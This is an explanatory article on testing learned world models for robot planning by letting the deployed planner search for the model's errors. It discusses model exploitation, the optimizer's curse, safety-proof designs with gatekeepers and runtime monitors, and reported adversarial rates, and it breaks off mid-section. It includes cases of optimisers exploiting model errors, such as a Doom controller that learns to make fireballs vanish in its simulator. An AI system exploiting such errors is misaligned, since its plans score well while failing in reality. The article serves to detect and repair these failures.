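# Using the Deployed Planner to Search for Errors in Its Own World Model

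## What does it mean to test a world model with the planner that will use it?

A world model is a program that predicts the results of a course of action. A planner uses those predictions to search for the best thing to do. Robots and driving systems combine the two so that they can simulate thousands of courses of action and carry out only one. The combination fails when the model is wrong about the course the planner picks. Developers commonly test a world model on recorded data, which shows how well it predicts things that have already happened. One proposal is to let the planner choose the test cases instead. Developers would run the planner against the model before deployment, either unchanged or modified, and compare the predictions with what really happens.

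### A robot, a wall and a door

Suppose a robot has to reach a spot in the next room through a door in the wall. This example is based on the Wall task, a simulated navigation problem that Tian, Wen and Li (2026) used in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* to study how planning goes wrong.

The robot's *state* is its situation at a given moment, here its position relative to the walls and the door. An *action* is one small movement. The next state depends on the current state and the action, and because chance may also play a part, this rule is usually written as a probability, p(s′ | s, a). A *world model* approximates the rule, and engineers either train it on data or write it by hand. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people also use the term for video generators and learned simulators. In planning, it has a narrower meaning, a model that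 takes a state and a sequence of actions and predicts what follows.

Many learned models never work with the true state. DINO-WM, the released model that Tian and colleagues ran on the Wall task, turns a camera image into a long list of numbers (a *latent state*) and predicts the next list. The latent state can lose information. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If the latent state loses the obstacle's location, the model may predict a clear path and the planner may select it.

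The *planner* in the Wall experiments is the cross-entropy method, or CEM. It starts with a *proposal distribution*, a probability distribution over action sequences, and draws 300 candidates from it. The model predicts where each one ends. Each candidate then gets a *score*, which here is a cost: the distance, in the model's latent space, between the predicted end and a picture of the goal. CEM keeps the 30 candidates with the lowest cost, refits the proposal distribution to those 30, and draws again. After 30 rounds it has scored 9,000 sequences, and it returns the average of the final distribution as its plan. The robot carries that out, and this is the *executed plan*. (Many systems execute only the first part and then plan afresh.)

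An executed plan can fail because the search missed a good plan that the model would have rated highly, or because the model rated a bad plan highly. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that a different planner, with the same models, costs and budgets, avoided 74 of 135 reported failures (about 55%), so the search caused at least that many. A success rate therefore measures the model and planner together, and a failed run alone doesn't show which of them caused the failure.

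A test of the model is concerned with the second kind of failure. Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if it succeeds in the model's prediction but fails when the robot carries it out. In one of their Wall problems, CEM's plan reached the goal after 10 rounds. After 30 rounds, the model still predicted that the plan would reach the goal, but in the simulator it ended on the wrong side of the wall. To measure how often this happens, they take the problems that the plan from at least one round solves and calculate the share that the final plan fails, which they call the planner's *adversarial rate*. If 100 problems are solved in at least one round and the final plan fails 20 of them, the rate is 20%. The broader term is *model exploitation*, which means that optimizing against a model favours behaviour that is better in the model and worse in reality. This requires no ill intent, because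 a search that keeps high-scoring plans also keeps those that the model scores highly by mistake.

### What a safety proof asks of the model

On the Wall task, a wrong plan means trying again. Some AI safety research relies far more heavily on the world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of designs with three components. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may therefore fail in the real world if the model is wrong. For example, a verifier might prove that the door robot never touches the wall, but if the model places the wall ten centimetres from its true position, the robot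 can still hit it even though the proof is valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues accordingly require the model to answer queries about what would happen as a result of a given output, and to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, overstating the range of possible outcomes where it cannot be exact. It should also indicate where it applies and how uncertain it is, so that people can audit it or monitor it during operation. The authors rank the options from Level 0, no explicit model, to Level 5, a specification that must hold in all possible worlds. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, which roughly describes DINO-WM. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 requires formal verification that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law.

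One of their footnotes shows how model error weakens a safety proof. Suppose the specification covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is provably safe in the model is then safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000. The calculation requires an ε that holds for the steps the system will really take. If the planner tends to choose steps for which the model's predictions are too optimistic, its ε may be much larger than the error rate measured on recorded data.

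The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has been running a programme on such designs since mid-2024. Its original thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", a separate AI that keeps an autonomous agent within agreed limits. The mathematical models behind the gatekeeper were to count as "ground truth" about what might occur in deployment and as the "root of trust" for certification, so teams of humans had to audit them. The programme's current director, Ammann, has since cancelled the machine-learning strand, moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and verification, and made cybersecurity the first application (*Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0, May 2026). Even so, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI takes over more of the proving, and people still have to check both.

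*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes at length a critic who thinks no one can build a model that deserves so much trust. The critic argues that the guarantees will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, and gives the example of the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee about the landing.

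The reply accepts that a model never matches the world exactly, but argues that it only needs to be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true. A model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 can be right without giving the temperature. The designers want a *sound overapproximation*, a model that allows for everything that can happen and perhaps for some things that cannot. During operation, a monitor compares incoming data with the model's predictions and hands control to a more cautious backup when they diverge. The reply cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation that represented the squishy rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot won matches against people even though nobody had certified an error bound for the springs.

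Soundness is a weaker requirement than exactness, and the critic's argument does not directly apply to it. But soundness has to hold in every situation the system gets into. If the model rules out something that does happen in even one of them, the guarantee fails, and a few wins at table tennis are no evidence that the model has no such errors. The monitor helps with errors that show up slowly, but with Wang and colleagues' hidden obstacle, the system may have too little time to stop after the first sign of a mismatch. So somebody who is good enough at finding these errors has to look for them beforehand.

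### The reach problem

The *reach* of a search is the set of plans and states that it finds with non-negligible probability within its budget. If the deployed planner's reach includes plans or states outside the tester's reach, a model can pass every test and still be wrong about them.

Suppose the model shows a gap in the wall where there is none, and a random action sequence has a one in a million chance of going through it. A tester who draws 9,000 random sequences has about a 0.9% chance of hitting the gap, and will most likely pass the model. CEM also scores 9,000 sequences, but it uses the scores from each round to decide where to sample in the next. If sequences that end near the false gap score a little better than the rest, each refit shifts the proposal distribution further towards them, and by the last rounds a large share of the candidates may go through the gap.

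The nearest published statement of the problem concerns red-teaming, in which people try to provoke an AI system into unsafe behaviour before its release. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that red-teamers can miss serious failures, and that an adversary may always be better than they were at finding dangerous inputs. They give the example of ChatGPT, which was evaluated for months before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. With a world model, no hostile user is necessary, because the planner deployed with it is already a stronger searcher than the testers.

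Wang and colleagues make a similar point when they write that the planner's search distribution determines which parts of the learned dynamics matter most. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) likewise concludes that when a policy trains inside a learned simulator, accuracy on logged data is no longer enough, and the simulator must also be reliable in the states the policy visits.

Using the planner as its own tester is meant to close the gap by construction, because the same search on the same problems has the same reach. This requires the tester to match the deployed planner exactly. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a planner as a fixed operator that turns a supplied world into a policy, and its definition fixes the planner's search procedure, the information it has access to, its budget and its randomization. Changing any of these makes it a different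 planner. The budget matters in the Wall problem described above, where a tester who stopped CEM after 10 rounds would have seen a plan that worked, while a robot that ran all 30 would have ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

### Four ways to put the planner to work

Every form of the test needs a *reference*, a source of true outcomes to compare with the model's predictions. The reference can be the real system, a trusted simulator, an expert or a known physical law, but not the model itself. The forms differ mainly in what they search for and how much they require from the reference.

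The simplest test is to run the planner unchanged. Tian and colleagues give CEM its usual budget on each problem and execute its plan in the simulator after every round. This requires no training, and they suggest trying about 50 problems first. The simulator has to run 30 plans per problem, or one if only the final plan is of interest. However, the test does not check the plans that the planner rejected. If the model wrongly predicts that a door is shut, the planner will not send the robot through it, and no executed plan will reveal the mistake. Zhu, Chen and colleagues prove more generally that even when a model is exact everywhere the deployed system goes, the deployed episodes can fail to show whether the model or the decision rule caused the losses, because that depends on actions the system never tried.

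A tester can instead sample the proposal distribution and check candidates before any are eliminated by score, including some that the planner would reject. This requires access to the planner's internals and a reference that can handle plans nobody would want a real robot to execute, usually a simulator. CEM refits the distribution every round, so the tester learns little about the thirtieth round from samples of the first, and has to save the distribution at each round and sample from all of them.

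How varied these samples are depends on the planner's design. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026) searches for short corrections when a robot's normal policy has gone wrong, drawing candidates from a distribution centred on the action that policy would have taken. The candidates must be varied enough to include a correction, but implausible actions push the model outside its training data, where the planner can exploit the model's errors. Centring the distribution reduces this exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. A test that sampled from the same distribution would be equally narrow, so it would suit this planner but would be a poor test for one that searches more freely.

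The third option keeps the search procedure but replaces its objective, which turns the planner into an *error-hunter*. CEM now keeps the 30 candidates whose predicted outcomes are furthest from the true ones, instead of the 30 with the lowest predicted cost. This search can find the door that the model wrongly treats as shut, because it selects for large errors whether they make a plan look better or worse. However, it needs the reference inside the loop. At the Wall settings, the reference must supply 9,000 true outcomes per problem, compared with at most 30 for the unchanged planner. The search may also find errors that the unchanged planner would never encounter. For example, the model may predict badly what happens when the robot spins on the spot for 25 actions, but a planner looking for a route to the next room would have little reason to choose those actions.

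To keep the hunt relevant, a tester can reward prediction error and penalize distance from normal behaviour. Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *PROWL*, did this in Minecraft with a trained policy in place of a planner. In outline, their hunter maximizes

error score − c × KL(hunter ‖ anchor)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the hunter's choice of actions departs from that of an anchor, in their case a frozen copy of a pretrained Minecraft-playing policy. At the lowest value of c that they tried, the hunter drifted into thrashing the camera about. With c at zero the formula gives back the free error-hunter, and as c grows the hunter comes to behave like the anchor.

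A test of a deployed planner would have to use the planner's own behaviour as the anchor, in addition to having the reference inside the loop. The penalty needs a probability for each plan. CEM's proposal distribution gives one for each candidate but not for the plan CEM finally returns, so the tester would have to run the planner many times to estimate how likely it is to return a given plan. The tester also has to choose c, which determines how far from ordinary planning an error can be and still count.

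### A label, and a confusing neighbour

"On-policy model checking" is a convenient description of this kind of test, but it isn't the name of an established method. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" refers to data produced by the policy under study. Strictly, an *on-policy check* therefore tests the world model on plans and states that the deployed planner produces. Running the planner unchanged is a clear case, and sampling its proposal distribution is close to one. The two error-hunters use the planner's machinery but produce their own plans, and only measurement can show whether those plans lead to the same errors.

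The other half of the label can be confused with classical model checking, a computer science technique for verifying hardware and software. A classical model checker takes a formal model as given and explores every state it can reach to test a property, such as "the two doors of the airlock are never open together". It returns either a proof that the property holds or a counterexample. An on-policy check tests the model itself, and searches only the part of it that the planner visits. Dalrymple and colleagues rank methods for verifying an AI system from Level 0 to Level 10. If we apply their scale to tests of a world model, an error-hunter resembles the automated search for failures at Level 4. The strong guarantees they want begin at Level 8, where the tester can also calculate how much of the state space remains unexplored.

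## Why does ordinary planning find a model's errors?

A planner ranks plans by their predicted cost, because it has no access to the true one. *Search or Scoring?* (2026), which examines why planners with visual world models fail, splits the predicted cost of a plan a into two parts:

ĉ(a) = c(a) + ε(a)

The planner searches for the plan a with the lowest predicted cost, ĉ(a) = c(a) + ε(a), where c(a) is the cost the plan would really have and ε(a) is the prediction error. This search favours plans with a low real cost, but it also favours plans with a large negative error, whose cost the model underestimates. The planner can't separate real cost from error because it only has their sum.

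Only the part of the model's error that varies from plan to plan affects which plan the planner chooses. If the model places the end of every plan five units too close to the goal, the ranking stays the same and the planner chooses the same plan.

Suppose the planner picks a plan â, although another candidate, a*, is really the best. It picked â because ĉ(â) ≤ ĉ(a*). Writing out both sides and rearranging gives

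c(â) − c(a*) ≤ ε(a*) − ε(â)

The left side measures how much worse â is than a*. It can't exceed the difference between the model's errors on those two plans, however many others the planner considered. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, proves a bound of this kind, and *CriticJEPA* (2026) gives a looser one based on the range of errors across all the candidates. An error on either plan can cause the mistake. The model may make â look better than it is, or make a* look worse, as when it treats an open door as shut.

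### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a model can be unsafe even if its errors average out to zero, when a decision-maker uses it to pick the option with the best estimate. Suppose an analyst compares three investments that are all really worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so an analyst who picks that investment will get 0.85 less than estimated, on average.

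The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose now that every plan a robot considers would really end 10 units from its goal, and that the model's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The expected error of the plan with the lowest predicted cost then follows from a formula in Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*:

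| Candidates | Expected error of the chosen plan | Expected predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.85 | 9.15 | 10 |
| 30 | −2.04 | 7.96 | 10 |
| 300 | −2.88 | 7.12 | 10 |
| 9,000 | −3.83 | 6.17 | 10 |

Searching more candidates improves the predicted outcome, but the plan stays as bad as before. The predicted outcome improves slowly, by less than one standard deviation when the search goes from 300 candidates to 9,000.

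Real plans differ in quality, which weakens the curse. If the three investments' true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54, and the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* their paper (2007). The original gave 0.22 and 0.00 because of a mistake in the simulation.)

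The share of the chosen plan's apparent advantage that is error depends on how much the errors vary compared with the true costs. If both are normal and independent, with standard deviations σ for the errors and τ for the true costs, that share is on average σ²/(σ² + τ²). For example, with 300 candidates and σ = 1, the candidates might differ widely early in a search, say τ = 2. The chosen plan then looks 6.4 units better than the average candidate, of which 5.1 are real and 1.3 are error. Late in the search, nearly all the candidates are decent, say τ = 0.5. The chosen plan then looks 3.2 units better than average, of which 0.6 are real and 2.6 are error. The model is as accurate as before, but the candidates' true costs are now so similar that its errors account for most of the differences in predicted cost.

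Tian and colleagues measured something very close to this on the Wall task. They executed 50 candidates from a round of CEM and compared predicted with true costs. In round 10, on average 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. In round 20, only 44% did, so CEM was by then selecting mostly on error. The share may have fallen because the candidates became more alike, because the search moved to plans that the model predicts less well, or both.

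*Search or Scoring?* concludes that when the model's errors are small compared with the gap between good and bad candidates, a failure means that the search never tried a good one. If the errors are large, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost is usually the one the model overrates most, and a larger search mainly lowers the predicted cost rather than the actual cost.

Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy, which Muehlhauser (2011) explains in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Before choosing a plan, the planner combines each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme estimates towards the prior. This gives a less biased prediction, but not necessarily a better plan. If the prior and the uncertainty are the same for every candidate, the adjustment leaves their order unchanged and the planner executes the same plan. To change the choice, the planner needs information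 about which predictions are less reliable.

### CEM, round by round

So far the candidates have been a fixed set. CEM generates new ones in every round, so it can find errors that are rare in its first samples. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) demonstrates the algorithm on a guessing game. The computer has to find a hidden string of ten digits, 1111100000, and each guess reveals only how many digits match.

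1. *Sample.* Draw 50 strings in which each digit is 1 with probability 0.5.
2. *Score.* Count the matches for each string.
3. *Keep the best.* Select the top 10%, here five strings.
4. *Refit.* For each position, set the new probability of a 1 to the share of the selected strings that have a 1 there.
5. *Repeat* with the new probabilities.

After one round, the probability of a 1 in the second position had wrongly fallen to 0.4, but the next round raised it to 0.8. After three rounds all ten probabilities were correct. Converging this fast can also make mistakes permanent. The first refit used only a handful of strings and set four positions to a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so every later sample had the same digits there. Those digits happened to be right, but with a faulty score they could have been wrong, and no later round would have corrected them.

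In a robot's planner, the digits become continuous actions, and the refit sets the mean and spread of a normal distribution. Suppose the robot is standing against a wall, and the model wrongly predicts that any push stronger than 2.5 will carry it through. CEM draws 300 pushes from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and about two of them exceed 2.5. These two score far better than the rest, so they are among the 30 that CEM keeps. The wall blocks all the other pushes equally, so the remaining 28 are a typical sample of them. The refit moves the mean to 0.17 and widens the standard deviation to 1.18. About seven pushes then exceed 2.5 in the second round, and about 40 in the third. All 30 pushes that CEM keeps from the third round exceed 2.5, and in the fourth round the model predicts that about 260 of the 300 will carry the robot through the wall.

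Whether the planner finds an error depends on its first samples. There is a 15% chance that none of the first 300 pushes exceeds 2.5, where the error begins, and then the first refit has no samples of the error to move towards. If the error began only at a push of 4, about 99% of first rounds would miss it. A wider starting distribution would hit it more often, so changing the starting distribution also changes which errors the search can find.

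For refitting to lead to larger errors, neighbouring plans must also share the error. In the table above, each plan's error was independent of the others, so drawing candidates close to an overrated plan would not find larger ones. When an error covers a whole region of similar plans, however, each refit puts more candidates inside that region.

An error of this kind caused the failures on the Wall task. Tian and colleagues traced it to the released training data, in which each unit of action moves the robot two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and it predicts that an action changes the robot's position by half as much as it really does. The failing plans rely on this error and use actions that are too large.

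### Random shooting and gradient descent

The simplest alternative to CEM is *random shooting*, which draws all its candidates at once from a fixed distribution and returns the one with the best predicted score. It suffers from the basic optimizer's curse, but it can't concentrate its search around an error because it never refits the distribution.

A model can still be fairly reliable on one planner's candidate plans and misleading on another's. *CriticJEPA* took plans from several sources, executed them from identical simulator states, and measured how much further from the goal they ended than the model had predicted. This gap was smallest, on average, for a proposal method that takes the goal into account, and choosing among that method's plans also gave the best results.

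*Gradient-based planning* uses more of the model. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, start with a random action sequence, let the model predict where it ends, and compute how the predicted cost would change with a small change to each action. The planner then moves all the actions a little way downhill and repeats. In symbols, each step is

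a ← a − η∇ĉ(a), where ∇ĉ(a) = ∇c(a) + ∇ε(a)

and η is the step size. The planner follows the slope of the error along with the slope of the true cost.

A model can be accurate and still have misleading slopes. An error of 0.01 × sin(1000a) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10, and a planner could easily get stuck in one of the ripples. A broad slope can instead lead the planner far from the training data. Parthasarathy and colleagues suspect both problems. They point out that training a model to predict the next state does nothing specific to make its slopes well behaved, and that the optimization often finds adversarial action sequences unlike anything in the training data. With the DINO-WM model on a maze task, plain gradient descent solved 12% of problems, a refined version called Adam 24%, and CEM 90%. These figures alone don't show how many failures came from model errors and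 how many from the search getting stuck.

*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) gives more direct evidence by plotting predicted against real rewards for different planners using the same model. On Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints to control, Adam exploited the model's errors much more than CEM did. When the planners had to replan after every action, CEM scored about 11,000 on average, while Adam failed completely because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. On Cartpole, where the only action is to push a cart, neither planner exploited the model, which was already very good after a few episodes. Boney and colleagues argue that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to exploit a model's errors.

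A tester can't assume that a gradient-based planner will find every error that a sampling planner such as the cross-entropy method (CEM) finds, and more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared a planner that uses gradients with ones that only sample, on a simulated navigation task. With plans of ten steps, every planner overestimated its score by about 2 points, and the gradient-based one did so the least (2.05, against up to 2.19 for the others). With 20 or 30 steps it overestimated the most, but by a small margin, and a hybrid of gradients and sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling did. Much of the overestimation common to all the planners came from a value estimate that the designers had deliberately fitted on the high side.

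### An algorithm for rare events

According to de Boer and colleagues, CEM grew out of a method that Reuven Rubinstein published in 1997 for estimating the probability of rare events in complex networks. He began adapting it to optimization in 1999.

Their tutorial illustrates the original use with a small network of five links with random lengths. The task is to estimate how often the shortest route across it is at least 2 units long, which is about 1.3 times in 100,000. Ordinary simulation needed 100 million samples and 6,350 seconds for a precise estimate. In each round, CEM drew 1,000 samples, took the longest 10%, and refitted the distribution towards them. The cut-off for the longest 10% rose from 0.58 in the first round to the required 2 in the fifth. CEM then drew 100,000 samples from the final distribution and got an equally precise estimate in three seconds.

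The refitted distribution makes long routes far too common, so the algorithm corrects for this by multiplying each sample by a weight, which is the sample's probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one. A planner leaves this weight out because its starting distribution is arbitrary, so it doesn't matter how probable a good plan was under it. Apart from that, de Boer and colleagues call the two versions "almost the same".

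The score therefore determines whether CEM plans or searches for errors. A tester who also wants to know how often those errors would occur under the original distribution has to restore the importance weight.

### The agent that stopped the fireballs

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known early case. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a world model on a scene from the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs and the player has to survive as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps. Then they trained a small controller entirely inside the model, using an evolutionary search called CMA-ES. In early experiments, the controller found two tricks that don't work in the real game. In some runs, it moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made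 it vanish.

Ha and Schmidhuber also varied the model's randomness with a setting called temperature. At the low temperature of 0.1, the controller survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the model and 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 of a player acting at random. This gap is weaker evidence of exploitation than the vanishing fireballs, because at that temperature the model's monsters never fired whatever the player did, so nearly any controller would have scored well in the model without having to find an error. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder to exploit, and the controller lasted 918 steps in it and 1,092 in the real game.

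This search was for a policy and took place before the agent played the real game, whereas CEM searches for a new plan each time. But both searches select in the same way. Later in 2018, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues used the name "planner overfitting" in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* for behaviour that a planner has optimized to exploit its model's errors.

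In 2019, Boney and colleagues described planning as "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". Their example was a simulated chemical reactor, in which a planner had to raise production by adjusting three valves. They trained a model on about half a million steps of ordinary operation, then used the Adam optimizer to optimize a 30-hour plan against it for 10,000 iterations. The plan changed the valve settings abruptly. When they applied it to the simulated reactor, the results differed greatly from the prediction and the pressure exceeded the permitted maximum. The planner exploited the model's errors even though the data set was large and there were only three controls. Part of the reason may be that the data came from a cautious conventional controller and so included few abrupt changes.

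These were individual cases. Tian and colleagues later measured the effect systematically, across several released models and planners.

### A biased error-finder

If planning favors errors that make a plan look better for its goal, then running an unchanged planner tends to find those errors, as long as its samples or gradients lead to them. It tends to avoid errors that make a plan look worse, and it finds errors that don't affect the goal only by chance.

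Suppose a vase stands beside the robot's door, and the model wrongly predicts that the robot can brush past without knocking it over. If the planner scores routes only by how close they bring the robot to the goal, the vase doesn't affect the score. A tester who compares the whole prediction with the outcome will notice the mistake if the chosen route goes past the vase, but the search doesn't make such a route more likely.

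Now suppose that the designers add a penalty for breaking the vase. If the model fails to predict that a route will break the vase, that route scores better than it should, so the planner now selects for the same error. Adding a safety rule to the planner's objective makes it search for places where the model wrongly predicts that the rule will hold. This is dangerous in deployment but useful in a test, because these are the errors that the tester most needs to find.

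This matters for the safety proofs that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, because the safety specification may cover something that the planner's cost function leaves out. Running the planner would then test the model's predictions about that thing only by accident.

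## How often do current planners end on a model error?

In November 2026, Tian and colleagues published the closest thing yet to an on-policy check of released systems. They ran ordinary planners on publicly available world models, executed the plans in a simulator, and counted how often a search found a plan that worked and then moved on to one that failed. This happened on 0% to 68% of the problems for which the search had found a working plan, depending on the model, task and planner.

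To explain why they call such plans adversarial, they optimized the colours in a mosaic of blocks until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with 99% probability. Planning is a similar search that adjusts actions instead of colours, to reach a goal instead of a label.

### Thirty rounds, thirty executions

The study covers three models. DINO-WM and JEPA-WM use the same ready-made image encoder but predict the next latent state differently. LeWM (LeWorldModel) learned its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels. The tasks are small. TwoRoom is a navigation task much like Wall, and in Cube a robot arm moves a cube. The others are pushing a T-shaped block (PushT), steering a ball through a maze (PointMaze) and moving a two-jointed arm into a target pose (Reacher).

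On the main tasks, CEM runs its usual 30 rounds of 300 samples. Each plan has 25 actions, grouped into five blocks of five because the models predict only one state per block. Tian and colleagues execute the plan from every round and compare its predicted cost with its true cost, which they compute by applying the same formula to the image the simulator actually reaches. Any gap between the two costs therefore comes from the prediction.

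On Wall with DINO-WM, the plans solved 56% of the 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the 30 rounds, while the median true cost reached its minimum at round 11 and then rose. Success declined less on the other two main tasks, both with LeWM. It fell from a peak of 68% to 64% on Cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom. Across the three tasks, the search cut the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200, so a developer who watched only that number would have thought the plans were still improving.

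The Wall figures are worse than DINO-WM users would normally see, because the released protocol for that task stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the decline. The first plan from that shorter search solved 54% of the problems.

### The adversarial rate

On Wall, CEM found a working plan in at least one round for 122 of the 148 problems. The final plan failed on 64 of those 122, an adversarial rate of 52%. The rate includes only problems solved in some round because an earlier success proves that CEM had found a solution, so a later failure means that the search replaced a working plan with a failing one. Tian and colleagues could compare the predicted costs of the two plans on 61 of the Wall problems and 21 of the Cube problems, and the failing plan had the lower predicted cost every time.

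They ran the same test on thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Some use MPPI (model predictive path integral control), a relative of CEM that averages its samples, giving more weight to those with a low predicted cost. The last column of the table shows the success rate of the final plan, first for the planner alone and then with a repair called the round-trip check, explained below.

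| Model | Task | Planner | Solved in some round | Failed by final plan | Adversarial rate | Success, alone → with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% | 24% → 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% | 39% → 76% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% | 37% → 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% | 56% → 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% | 62% → 72% |
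| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% | 64% → 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% | 71% → 75% |
| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% | 82% → 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% | 77% → 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% | 86% → 80% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% | 67% → 52% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% | 92% → 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% | 100% → 92% |

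Tian and colleagues conclude that the seven planners with model-error rates of 14% or more need repair and that the other six are sound. High rates occur with all three models and both planners.

The PointMaze result helps explain why earlier work was more reassuring about CEM. Parthasarathy and colleagues measured the gap between predicted and true cost for CEM on that task and found almost none, while the gap for gradient descent grew as it optimized. The new test's results match theirs on PointMaze, but their finding does not hold on Wall or Reacher.

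The adversarial rate leaves out every problem that no round solved. On Wall, the final plan failed on 90 problems, 26 of which no round solved, and some of those 26 failures may also be due to model errors. If a model were so wrong that no plan ever worked, the rate would be undefined because its denominator would be zero.

The rate also makes the loss look larger because it compares one plan with the best of thirty. On Cube, CEM's final plans failed on 25 problems that earlier plans had solved, but they solved only about 9 fewer problems than the plans from the best single round, because the search also solved new problems. On Wall, the corresponding numbers are 64 and about 25. Some of these plans may end near the edge of the goal region, landing inside it in one round and outside it in the next. On Wall, though, the decline after round 11 is too large for such fluctuation alone to explain.

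### A mistake in the training data

The failures on Wall come from the mismatch in the released training data, where the stored positions change by only half as much as the images show. DINO-WM receives both as input. The images match the simulator, which multiplies each displacement by two, as Zhang and Li (2026) note in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*.

The model's validation loss looked normal, presumably because the held-out recordings contain the same mistake. The usual benchmark also showed little sign of the problem. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reported 96% success on Wall for an agent that could replan.

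To confirm the cause, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on positions corrected with the simulator. CEM's adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%, and its success rate rose from 39% to 82%. Extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement, because on a set of 50 problems, the same fine-tuning gave a success rate of only 42% with the original positions, compared with 84% with the corrected ones. Fine-tuning on positions read from the images, which doesn't require access to the simulator's internal state, gave an adversarial rate of 3% and a success rate of 85%.

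This is good evidence for testing with the planner, which revealed a fault that validation on recorded data had missed. It also makes the 52% a poor guide to how often CEM would exploit a model trained on clean data. The rates for Cube and Reacher are better guides, although nobody has traced their causes in the same way.

### Why the model can't flag its own bad plans

Tian and colleagues tested whether several scores could identify an adversarial plan from the model's prediction, without executing the plan. They used the problems that CEM had solved at some point, where each later plan either still worked or had turned adversarial. They report each score's AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

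The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. A standard novelty measure, the distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training example, scored 0.47 and 0.46. The best of several other novelty measures scored 0.56 and 0.63. These measures fail because the search has already selected plans whose predicted endings look like the goal, whether or not the plans work. All but one of the adversarial plans on Wall, and 95% of those on Cube, had predicted endings as close to the training data as a real image is.

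*Search or Scoring?* shows that on Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, DINO-WM's cost barely separates successes from failures because of the model's predictions, not the cost formula. The formula separated them with an AUROC of 0.94 when it used the image that the simulator really reached, but only 0.54 when it used the model's prediction of that image.

The planned actions are slightly more informative. On Wall, the share of actions outside the range of the training data had an AUROC of 0.63. Tian and colleagues found that clipping every sampled action to that range lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were out of range before clipping, and the rate stayed at 16%. The failing plans there combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model predicts wrongly, so no limit on single actions can exclude them.

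### Reading the actions back

The round-trip check repairs the planner by testing whether a plan's actions are consistent with the movement the model predicts. A second network can estimate which actions would have caused the agent's predicted movement. A large difference between those actions and the planned ones suggests that something is wrong.

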